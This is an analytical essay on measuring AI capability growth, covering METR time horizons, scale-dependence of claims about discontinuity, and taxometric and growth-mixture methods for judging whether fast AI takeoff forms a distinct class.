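METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The best AIs at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

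METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

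log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve crosses 50 percent at t = 2^(α/β), which is the horizon. If an AI's horizon is two hours and β is 0.7, for example, it has a 67 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 33 percent chance on a four-hour task. For 80 percent reliability, the task must take no more than about half an hour.

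A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AIs usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a computer can score them.

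Equal ratios of time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty, although a time horizon seems a better scale than the ECI because it has a real zero and can double. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, allowing a task's difficulty for AIs to be any increasing function of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of a steadily improving AI would appear to jump as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

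### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026 the best AIs could do most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its collection in January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. As a result, the estimated horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported it as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

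The human times are another source of error. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting mistakes in them might reduce the best AIs' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

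In November 2026 METR published new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. AIs did worse when success depended on judgment. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

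Longer tasks can extend the old scale, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. Judgment is harder to measure because a computer can't check it. Even in programming, automatic checks can pass inadequate work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI agents' fixes that passed the tests.

The gap between tests and ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI in their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based horizons were estimates from ECI scores, not direct measurements by METR, so they include the errors of both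 scales. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, but it would take a lot of error to produce a factor of 33.

### Twenty steps and one answer

Another difficulty is that the same progress can look gradual on one scale and abrupt on another. Better tests would not remove it, because both scales can be accurate.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong, and mistakes occur independently. If each step succeeds with probability p, the answer is right with probability p²⁰.

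| Success per step | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a company releases these four AIs a year apart, progress appears to be slowing on a chart of single steps, with gains of 10, 5 and 4 points, but speeding up on a chart of whole answers, with gains of 11, 24 and 46 points. Both charts are accurate. A customer who needs complete answers would find the first AI useless and the last one valuable, so the abrupt change in usefulness is real, even though the ability to carry out a single step did not change abruptly.

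Researchers debated this effect in connection with "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, then rose sharply. The paper acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual gains.

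Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way models were scored explained most of the apparent jumps. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, its performance improved steadily with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similar way.

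Later work complicated this conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and this held even with continuous scores. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that did not, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump, even though the odds of learning the skill changed smoothly.

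Scoring can therefore create some jumps, but it doesn't account for all of them. Zhao's two groups became visible only when the researchers repeated the training, and nobody can repeat a takeoff.

### When a measure goes to infinity

Progress in reliability also looks different on different scales. An AI that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks fails once in 10 tasks on average. At 99 percent it fails once in 100, and at 99.9 percent once in 1,000. Its progress appears to level off on a chart of success rates, where it gains 9 points and then 0.9, but a chart of tasks per failure shows a tenfold improvement each time.

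Steady progress on one measure can even make another infinite. Suppose an AI's failure rate on a set of tasks starts at 10 percent and drops by one percentage point a month. The number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. The AI has only stopped making mistakes on that set of tasks, but someone who saw only a chart of tasks per failure might think an intelligence explosion was under way.

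Ord compares such cases to coordinate singularities in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre of the black hole. Ord thinks the time horizon resembles the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable at METR's kind of task, however long, and it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

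Ord's example of a scale that can be read in two ways is Elo, the rating system for chess players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a quantity called playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, it improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78 percent a year. After ten years it has gained 1,000 points, and its odds have grown by a factor of 316. Ord doubts that either description is the correct one.

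The time horizon has the same ambiguity. Lewis found that an AI's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it completes. He suggests that this relationship is exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at some tasks from METR's codebase, but few people would call them ten times as capable.

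Two Claude models show how the choice of scale affects the apparent size of a step. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. Lewis notes that, in minutes, this gain exceeded all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. At the average pace since 2019, a gain of 426 minutes would take about ten years. On a logarithmic scale, the step was 1.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months. The largest-step indicator would therefore show a historic break if measured in minutes, but only a good quarter's progress on a logarithmic scale.

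Ord identifies one property that doesn't depend on such choices. He calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, but tasks per failure and the success rate are not, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. If growth is singular on one measure, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, it is singular on every similar measure at the same date. For example, if a quantity passes every limit before that date, so does its logarithm.

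Super-exponential growth, where the growth rate keeps rising, lacks this property. For example, a capability A might grow as e^(t²), where t is in years.

| Year | A | log A | log(log A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 16 | 2.8 |

A grows faster than any exponential. Its logarithm grows as the square of time, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows more slowly every year. These measures all rank AIs in the same order and are similar in Ord's sense, yet progress looks explosive when measured by A and appears to slow down when measured by the double logarithm.

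Singular growth is therefore a more robust idea than accelerating growth, but it is less useful to an observer. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. He also shows that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless the observer assumes the form of the equation.

### A rule for claims of discontinuity

A claim of discontinuity is independent of scale if it stays true on every other measure that ranks AIs in the same order. This is a demanding test, because any continuous history of progress can be turned into a straight line by giving each AI a score equal to the date when the best AI in the world first reached its level. On this scale, the leading AI's score rises by exactly one year per year, however fast the takeoff. The scale is useless for forecasting, but it ranks AIs correctly, so the order alone can't determine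 whether continuous progress is accelerating.

A jump, meaning a sudden change in level, is different because if no AI has ever existed between two levels, no change of scale can put one there. But AI companies release models one at a time, so there is always some gap. People who claim a discontinuity mean that a particular gap is unusually large, and the size of a gap does depend on the scale.

A kink, or sudden change in slope, falls in between. If the rate of progress doubles overnight, it doubles at that moment on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same factor. But the scale itself can have a kink. METR built its older collection from a set of very short tasks and a set of longer ones, and Lewis argues that crossing from one set to the other could by itself have made steady progress appear to speed up. If different companies'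 AIs show a kink at the same score but on different dates, the cause might be the way the test was put together or a real threshold in capability. A second measure made from unrelated tasks would help to tell which.

| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| AI passed the second milestone ten days after the first | Yes |
| The leader passed a milestone a year before anyone else | Yes |
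| No AI has existed between these two levels | Yes |
| Growth is singular | Yes, on similar measures |
| The rate of progress suddenly doubled | Yes, if the new scale is smooth |
| This was the largest step so far | No |
| Progress is exponential, or accelerating | No |

Claims that fail the test can still be worth making, but whoever makes them has to defend the unit. World output is easy to defend because people care about output itself. The percentage of complete answers is defensible for a customer who can't use partial ones. Lewis sees no such unit yet for "AI capability" in general, although he allows that a theory of intelligence might supply one, as thermodynamics did for temperature. Until then, anyone who says "AI advanced more this year than in the previous five" needs to name the measure, and the claim is much more credible if it also holds on the logarithm of that measure.

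## How taxometric tests tell a category from a dimension

Good indicators don't by themselves show whether cases fall into groups. In the invented depression example, a tenth of the population belonged to a separate group, yet a chart of symptom counts had only one peak. *Detecting latent clinical taxa by fallible quantitative indicators lacking an accepted criterion* (Meehl, 1965) describes the general problem of a clinician who suspects that patients belong to two distinct classes, but has only unreliable signs and no independent way to check who belongs to which. Meehl developed taxometrics to find out whether schizotypy, the term psychologists use for vulnerability to schizophrenia, was such a class.

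### Why a hidden group produces a peak

The best-known procedure is MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance". It needs at least three indicators. Researchers sort people by one indicator, divide them into slices, and calculate the covariance of two other indicators within each slice. (The covariance is positive if people who score above average on one indicator tend to score above average on the other, and zero if there is no such tendency.)

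Suppose researchers sort adults by height and check, at each height, whether people with deeper voices also have stronger grips. The shortest adults are nearly all women, and among women a deep voice has little to do with a strong grip. The same is true of the tallest adults, who are nearly all men. The middle group contains both sexes. Men tend to have deeper voices and stronger grips, so in that group the two traits go together, even though neither affects the other.

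A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a share p of the people in a slice belong to the taxon, and that indicators x and y are uncorrelated within each group. Set both scales so that people outside the taxon, whom Meehl called the complement, average zero, while members of the taxon average D₁ on x and D₂ on y. Across the whole slice, x averages pD₁ and y averages pD₂. The product xy averages D₁D₂ among members and zero among everyone else, so it averages pD₁D₂ across the slice. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages:

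cov(x, y) = pD₁D₂ − (pD₁)(pD₂) = p(1 − p)D₁D₂

If both differences are 2 standard deviations, the covariance is 0.36 in a slice where 10 percent of people belong to the taxon, 1.00 where half do, and 0.36 again where 90 percent do. The share p rises from slice to slice, so a plot of the covariances rises to a peak and then falls. Researchers can draw this curve without knowing who belongs to the taxon.

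A dimension gives a flatter curve. If depression is a matter of degree, two symptoms covary because both reflect how depressed a person is. Sorting people into slices by a third symptom narrows the range of depression within each slice by about the same amount. Since there are no groups to mix in different proportions, the covariance stays roughly constant from slice to slice.

### MAMBAC and L-Mode

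MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") needs only two indicators. Researchers rank people by one indicator, cut the ranking at a series of points, and at each cut calculate the average score on the other indicator above the cut minus the average below it. If there is a taxon, the difference is largest at the cut that best separates the groups. If there is a dimension, the difference is smallest in the middle, because a cut near either end isolates a few people who are extreme on one indicator and therefore likely to be extreme on the other.

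The table compares two imaginary populations. One has two equal-sized groups, the complement and the taxon, whose averages are 2 standard deviations apart on each indicator. The other has a single normally distributed dimension. In both, any two indicators have a correlation of 0.5 across the whole population, so correlation alone could not distinguish the populations. The complement averages 0 on the sorting indicator, and the taxon averages 2.

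| Sorting indicator | MAXCOV, taxon | MAXCOV, dimension | MAMBAC, taxon | MAMBAC, dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.43 |

L-Mode, or "latent mode", combines all the indicators into one estimate of each person's position on the latent variable, then plots how many people have each value. The plot should have two peaks if the variable is a taxon and one if it is a dimension. In the two-group population above, any single indicator shows only one peak, because two equal groups 2 standard deviations apart overlap too much to form separate peaks. Combining three indicators puts the groups about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a second peak appears.

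Meehl trusted a conclusion only if several different procedures agreed, preferably in different samples and with different indicators. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* reports support for a taxon from both MAXCOV and MAXEIG, a similar procedure that can handle more indicators at once. But those two nearly always agree, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

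### Comparing a real curve with simulated ones

For decades researchers judged the curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples that Meehl and a colleague had produced from artificial, normally distributed data. Real symptom scores are seldom normally distributed. If most people score near zero on every symptom, the curve may not resemble the textbook example for either a category or a dimension, and a researcher who expects a taxon can easily see one.

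Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, describe the remedy, which dates from 2007. A computer generates two large artificial populations, one with two groups and one that varies along a dimension. Both have the same distribution of scores and correlations between indicators as the real sample. The computer then draws many samples from each population, typically 100, and analyses them exactly as it analysed the real one. This shows researchers what results a taxon and a dimension would each produce in data like theirs.

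The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) turns the resemblance into a number. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, a study of German adolescents, gives the formula as

CCFI = F_dim / (F_dim + F_cat)

where F_dim is the typical distance between the real curve and the simulated dimensional one, and F_cat is the distance to the simulated categorical one. If the real curve is 0.08 from the dimensional curve and 0.02 from the categorical one, the CCFI is 0.80. An index of 1 is the strongest possible support for a taxon, 0 is the strongest for a dimension, and 0.5 means that both fit equally well. The index is not a probability. A value of 0.80 means that the real curve is four times as far from one simulation as from the other, and both could be a poor match.

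Researchers usually average the CCFI across procedures and draw no conclusion if the average is close to 0.5. Some treat 0.45 to 0.55 as undecided, others 0.40 to 0.60. The wider band leaves more studies undecided but produces fewer wrong conclusions.

Ruscio and Wang tested the method on artificial data with a known structure. With 600 cases, a quarter of them in the taxon, the average CCFI was 0.89. In a harder data set with 350 cases, lopsided scores and indicators that were correlated within each group, the CCFI was still 0.75, but the analysis put the taxon's share at 41 percent when the true figure was 25 percent. A study can therefore correctly detect a taxon but badly misestimate its size.

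The comparison is difficult partly because researchers must choose what share of cases belongs to a taxon before they can simulate it. They can repeat the comparison for every share from 2.5 to 97.5 percent and average the results, giving more weight to shares near the best estimate. In the harder data set, this lowered the CCFI to 0.635 but also lowered the estimated share to 33.5 percent, which was closer to the true share.

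### What the data need

Ruscio and Wang give these guidelines for a sample:

| Property | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | At least 300 |
| Cases in the suspected taxon | At least 50, and at least 10 percent of the sample |
| Indicators | At least 2, and at least 3 for MAXCOV or L-Mode |
| Possible values of each indicator | At least 4 |
| Difference between the groups on each indicator | At least 1.25 standard deviations |
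| Correlation between indicators within each group | No more than 0.30 |

The MAXCOV formula explains the last two guidelines. If the groups differ by 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator, the peak is only 0.39, compared with 1.00 for a difference of 2. If they differ by half a standard deviation, the peak is 0.06, which chance variation would easily hide. A correlation of 0.30 within the groups raises the whole curve. With a difference of 1.25, the covariance would then run from 0.30 to 0.69 instead of from zero to 0.39, and the curve would look more like that of a dimension. A sample that falls slightly short on one guideline can make up for it on another.

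Meeting the guidelines is not evidence of a taxon. Researchers have to divide the sample into groups to check the last two guidelines, before they know whether any groups exist, and splitting people by their scores guarantees that the halves will differ. Ruscio and Wang split a purely dimensional data set this way. The two halves differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on each indicator, and the correlations within them averaged 0.11 and 0.22, so the data met the guidelines. In their harder categorical data set, some correlations were above 0.30 within the true groups, but none were within the guessed groups.

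### Reading a published result

*Persistently ambiguous* (Carvalho, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether suicidal thinking is a category. The researchers gave one questionnaire to 2,014 adults in an online survey, but analysed only the 547 who reported some suicidal thinking on its screening questions. A second sample of 989 adults answered a five-question scale. The researchers dropped two of its questions, on how often people had suicidal thoughts and how well they could control them, because the answers hardly distinguished the suspected groups.

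| Sample | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | L-Mode | Average CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 547 adults | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 989 adults | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Carvalho and colleagues used the wider band and called both results undecided. Under the narrower band, the second result would be borderline dimensional, since its three values average just under 0.45. The disagreement between procedures matters more than either average. MAMBAC's results leaned towards a taxon in both samples, and MAXEIG's towards a dimension. In the first sample, estimates of the taxon's size ranged from 15 to 62 percent. A real taxon would probably have given more consistent estimates.

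It's also worth checking a paper's words against its numbers. One sentence in this paper reverses the results, describing MAMBAC as leaning towards a dimension and the other two procedures as leaning towards a taxon. The paper's overall conclusion is still correct.

### Five dimensions for every taxon

*Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011) reviewed 177 articles with more than half a million participants in total. Researchers had reported a taxon in 38.9 percent of 311 findings. After adjusting for differences in method and subject, the review estimated the true rate at 14 percent.

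A larger, later review, *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), analysed 317 findings from 183 articles that had used the CCFI. A dimension fitted better in 240 of them and a taxon in 53, and the other 24 were undecided. Mental disorders were no more likely to be taxa than ordinary personality traits were. Of the 25 findings on mood disorders, which include depression, most were dimensional and only five supported a taxon. On this evidence, a person with five symptoms of depression probably differs only in degree from a person with four.

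The review also compared these findings with 185 others from studies that had not used the index. It reports that studies using the CCFI were 4.88 times more likely to reach a dimensional conclusion, after allowing for differences in subject. That figure comes from a logistic regression and is best read as an odds ratio. The share of dimensional findings was about 76 percent with the index and 42 percent without it, which is less than double but still a large effect for a choice of statistical method.

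### Where false taxa come from

The change was starkest for schizotypy, the condition Meehl had set out to study. Haslam and colleagues count 33 findings on it from studies that did not use the CCFI, and 29 of those supported a taxon. Only one of the 11 findings from studies that used the CCFI supported a taxon.

Both sets of researchers could have been biased, in opposite directions. But Haslam and colleagues cite simulations in which the CCFI favoured neither answer. In one, the CCFI averaged across procedures identified the true structure 99.4 percent of the time. Judging graphs by eye has no comparable record, and researchers who did so also had to choose the procedures, the cuts and which graphs to publish. Each choice gave them another chance to find the taxon they expected.

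Lopsided data made it harder to tell a category from a dimension. Many symptoms are rare, so most people score near zero and a few score high. Scores near zero vary little, so they can't covary much, and the covariance may rise towards the high end even if there is only a dimension. A rare taxon also makes the curve rise at that end, because only the highest slices contain many of its members. *Robustness of taxometric analysis with skewed indicators* (Haslam and Cleland, 1996) found in a small simulation that lopsided scores seldom made MAXCOV produce a false taxon, but warned that a rare taxon and a lopsided dimension are easy to confuse.

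The CCFI can't correct for a badly chosen sample. Researchers who study a rare condition often recruit patients from a clinic and add them to a sample of the general public. The combined sample has many severe and mild cases but few in between, so the recruitment creates two groups. Toffalini and colleagues simulated this with a purely dimensional trait. They drew 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 from the top 1 percent. Across 1,000 repetitions, the CCFI had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47.

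In their review of autism, ADHD and language disorders, Toffalini and colleagues suspected that 31 of 85 analyses had mixed samples in this way. About 65 percent of those supported a taxon, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Most of the suspect analyses concerned autism, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference between conditions. In the wider literature, Haslam and colleagues found no clear relationship between combining samples and the CCFI. Perhaps most combined samples are less extreme than the simulated one, but a reader should still check how the researchers recruited people before looking at the CCFI.

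### The candidates that remain

Haslam and colleagues looked for variables where a majority of CCFI findings supported a taxon and at least two research groups had found one. Seven qualified: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, pedophilia and biological sex. The inclusion of biological sex is reassuring, since a test for categories should be able to detect it.

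The evidence for most of the others is thin. Apart from pedophilia and biological sex, each had just one replication, and the findings for pedophilia were split four to three. The evidence for autism and suicide risk also looks weaker now than it did in 2020. All the studies that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed on whether autism itself is a taxon had combined samples to some degree. They considered only one secondary analysis, of unaffected siblings, relatively free of this problem. Carvalho and colleagues' results on suicidal thinking, which is only part of suicide risk, were inconclusive and don't strengthen the case.

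Several of the candidate taxa involve addiction or something like it. Haslam and colleagues speculate that people may acquire such conditions through learning, which moves some of them into a distinct state, rather than being born into a separate group. For example, someone who gambles to recover losses may lose more and gamble more, while someone who stops after a small loss never enters that cycle. This is a guess about a few weakly supported taxa, but it is the part of the psychiatric record that most resembles arguments about self-improving AI.

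### What the tests can miss

Taxometric procedures compare exactly two groups with one or more dimensions. If people fell into three groups, the CCFI would still show which of the two simulations was closer to the data, but both would be wrong. Other methods, such as latent class models, can test for more groups but have their own weaknesses.

The tests can also miss a rare taxon. A survey of 600 people would contain about six members of a taxon that made up 1 percent of the population, far too few to produce a visible peak. Haslam and colleagues doubt that many dimensional findings are failures to detect small groups. Results were slightly more dimensional in larger samples, and studies of mental disorders had an average CCFI of about 0.40 in clinics, where patients are common, and 0.41 in the community. Toffalini and colleagues add that ADHD looked dimensional even in a sample where about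 72 percent of people had it. The objection is stronger for language disorders, since some samples contained fewer than 60 affected children, although one study that raised the number to about 100 still found a dimension.

Toffalini and colleagues raise a different problem for dimensional conditions. An indicator that separates severe from mild cases well must be closely tied to the underlying trait. Two such indicators will therefore be closely tied to each other, often even within the groups, where the guidelines say they shouldn't be. This probably explains why the CCFI was so often undecided in the simulation without mixing, where the trait was purely a dimension. A real dimension with good indicators may often give an undecided result, so readers shouldn't treat that result as partial evidence for a taxon.

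The tests also do not identify causes. With enough takeoffs and suitable indicators, they would find a taxon in the earlier treaty example, even though politics created the groups. In the example where self-improvement has a threshold but the early results form a continuum, they would support a dimension and would not reveal the threshold.

### From patients to takeoffs

Nobody appears to have published an argument about what this record implies for AI takeoff. The simplest approach would be to use the rate from psychology. Excluding a miscellaneous category, 46 of the 304 CCFI findings in the 2020 review (15 percent) supported a taxon. If fast takeoff were like the variables in that review, 15 percent would be a reasonable starting probability that it is a taxon.

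But psychology may be a poor guide to takeoff. Ruscio and Wang note that a disorder is likely to be a dimension if many separate influences, such as genes and stressful events, add up to cause it. A category usually requires a single decisive cause, a threshold, or causes that matter only in combination. Most differences between people seem to come from influences that add up. Takeoff might depend much more on a few large factors, such as whether AI can do research without human help, and on feedback that magnifies small differences.

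The miscellaneous category gives some reason to think that the 15 percent rate doesn't hold for every subject. It included biological sex, handedness, diabetes and marital discord, and 7 of its 13 findings (54 percent) supported a taxon. With so few findings, the underlying rate could easily be 25 or 80 percent. The items also have little in common with one another, let alone with takeoff.

The history of the method is more relevant than the rate at which it finds taxa. Earlier researchers, who judged curves by eye, reported a taxon in 57.8 percent of findings, while those who used the CCFI found one in 16.7 percent. If the lower figure is the true rate, both groups studied similar subjects, and the earlier researchers never missed a real taxon, then no more than 29 percent of the taxa they reported were real, and they saw a taxon in about half of the cases where there was only a dimension.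 Even on these assumptions, which are generous to the earlier researchers, a taxon seen by eye should only double the odds that there was one.

People who divide takeoffs into fast and slow have even less evidence than the psychologists, who at least had data from patients, so the impression that there are two kinds of takeoff should count for little. Someone who gave even odds that fast takeoff is a taxon, only because the two seem so different, should probably lower that to about one in four, though this number is a judgement, not a calculation. The psychologists' record has much less bearing on an argument that some specific mechanism would make takeoffs of intermediate speed less likely, because mistakes about schizotypy are no evidence about how strongly AI research feeds back on itself.

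## Looking for classes among many takeoffs, simulated and historical

A test for hidden groups needs hundreds of cases, and the world will have at most one AI takeoff. Forecasters run computer models of takeoff many times with different settings, and each run could count as a case. Past economic transitions and technological breakthroughs could also serve as cases, though there are fewer of them and they had other causes.

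Researchers could apply taxometric procedures to either simulated or historical takeoffs, but those procedures only test whether cases fall into two groups or along a continuum. Psychologists have other methods for cases that unfold over time, such as children learning to read or patients recovering from depression. These methods suit takeoff better because they allow any number of groups and use the whole course of each case. However, they have a well-known flaw, which is that they can find groups that don't exist.

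### Sorting trajectories into classes

Latent class analysis assumes that a population contains hidden classes and that the indicators are independent within each class. A computer estimates how large each class is and how common each indicator is among its members. It starts from a guess, calculates each case's probability of belonging to each class, re-estimates the classes from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

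Suppose researchers record three features of every takeoff: whether it lasted less than a year, whether one project led by more than six months, and whether it surprised most governments. Suppose also that in the best-fitting model, 30 percent of takeoffs belong to a class in which each feature has an 80 percent probability, and the rest belong to a class in which that probability is 10 percent. A takeoff with one of the three features has a 14 percent chance of belonging to the smaller class. With two features the chance is 86 percent, and with all three it is over 99 percent.

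A growth mixture model does something similar with trajectories. If researchers could measure AI capability every month in many takeoffs, they might describe takeoff i by

log Aᵢ(t) = sᵢ + gᵢt + error

where A is capability, s is the starting level and g is the growth rate. (A curved trajectory needs another term, for instance one in t².) Every takeoff has its own s and g, and within a class these values scatter around the class average in a bell curve. A two-class model might have one class in which capability doubles about once a year and another in which it doubles about once a month.

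The computer doesn't discover the number of classes by itself. Researchers fit a model with one class, then two, then three, and compare them. More classes always fit the data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the fitted model. A lower score is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. They also tend to reject a solution if one of its classes is tiny or makes no sense.

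All of this assumes that the members of each class follow a bell curve. If the members of a single class are distributed differently, two bell curves may fit them better than one, even though there is no second class.

### How one skewed population becomes two classes

Bauer and Curran (2003) demonstrated this problem in *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models* by fitting growth mixture models to simulated repeated measurements from a single population. The fit statistics usually favoured one class, correctly, when the data were normally distributed, but nearly always favoured more than one when the data were skewed. Two classes can closely match one skewed population because a tall, narrow bell curve beside a low, wide one adds up to a lopsided hump. Bauer and Curran argued that a better fit can't show whether such classes are real.

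Lengths of time are often skewed because they can't be negative but some are very long. Imagine 1,000 takeoffs from a single population in which the median length is one year and the natural logarithm of length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of them last between 4 months and 2.7 years, and about 3 percent last more than 7 years. The distribution of lengths has a skewness of (e + 2)√(e − 1), or about 6.2, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

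Fitting bell curves to takeoff lengths in years can make a population with no groups in it look as if it contains separate classes of fast and slow takeoff. The best single curve has a mean of 1.6 years and a standard deviation of 2.2 years, so it implies that 22 percent of takeoffs have negative lengths. Two curves fit far better, even if a researcher just cuts the sample at 2.7 years and fits one curve to each side. The BIC falls from about 4,390 to about 3,440, when a difference of 10 counts as strong. The shorter class contains 84 percent of takeoffs and averages about one year, and the longer class averages about five.

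The second class disappears when the researcher takes logarithms, because one bell curve then describes the population exactly. Adding a second class means estimating three more quantities, which raises the BIC by 21, and fitting chance variation more closely would usually lower it by only a few points.

The researcher can't use the BIC to decide whether to take logarithms, and needs a reason from outside the statistics. There is a decent case for taking them with lengths of time, since going from six months to a year seems like the same sort of change as going from five years to ten. Taking logarithms also wouldn't hide every real group. If takeoffs lasted either a few weeks or several decades, with nothing in between, the gap would exist on any scale.

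The number of humps in a chart is less robust than a gap because it can depend on the scale. Suppose half of all takeoffs come from a group with a median of one year and half from a group with a median of 20 years, and the natural logarithms of the durations have a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A chart of the logarithms has two humps, but a chart in years has only one, because the slower group spreads over so many years that it forms a tail instead of a second peak. Anyone who counts the humps in a forecast should therefore say which scale they used.

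### One hump in Davidson's runs

Davidson's three-year forecast for the step from 20 to 100 percent of human work comes from *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 report for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. The forecast is the median of many simulated runs, each with settings drawn at random from the ranges Davidson thought plausible. The report calls this step a "capabilities takeoff" because it concerns what AI could readily do, not how widely people use it.

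The table shows the distribution of the runs. The last column divides each row's share by the number of doublings in length that the row covers, which puts the rows on a logarithmic scale.

| Length of takeoff | Share of runs | Share per doubling of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 years | 9% | 6% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 years | 10% | 17% |
| 1.2 to 2.9 years | 30% | 24% |
| 2.9 to 7.6 years | 30% | 22% |
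| 7.6 to 12.5 years | 10% | 14% |
| 12.5 to 28 years | 9% | 8% |

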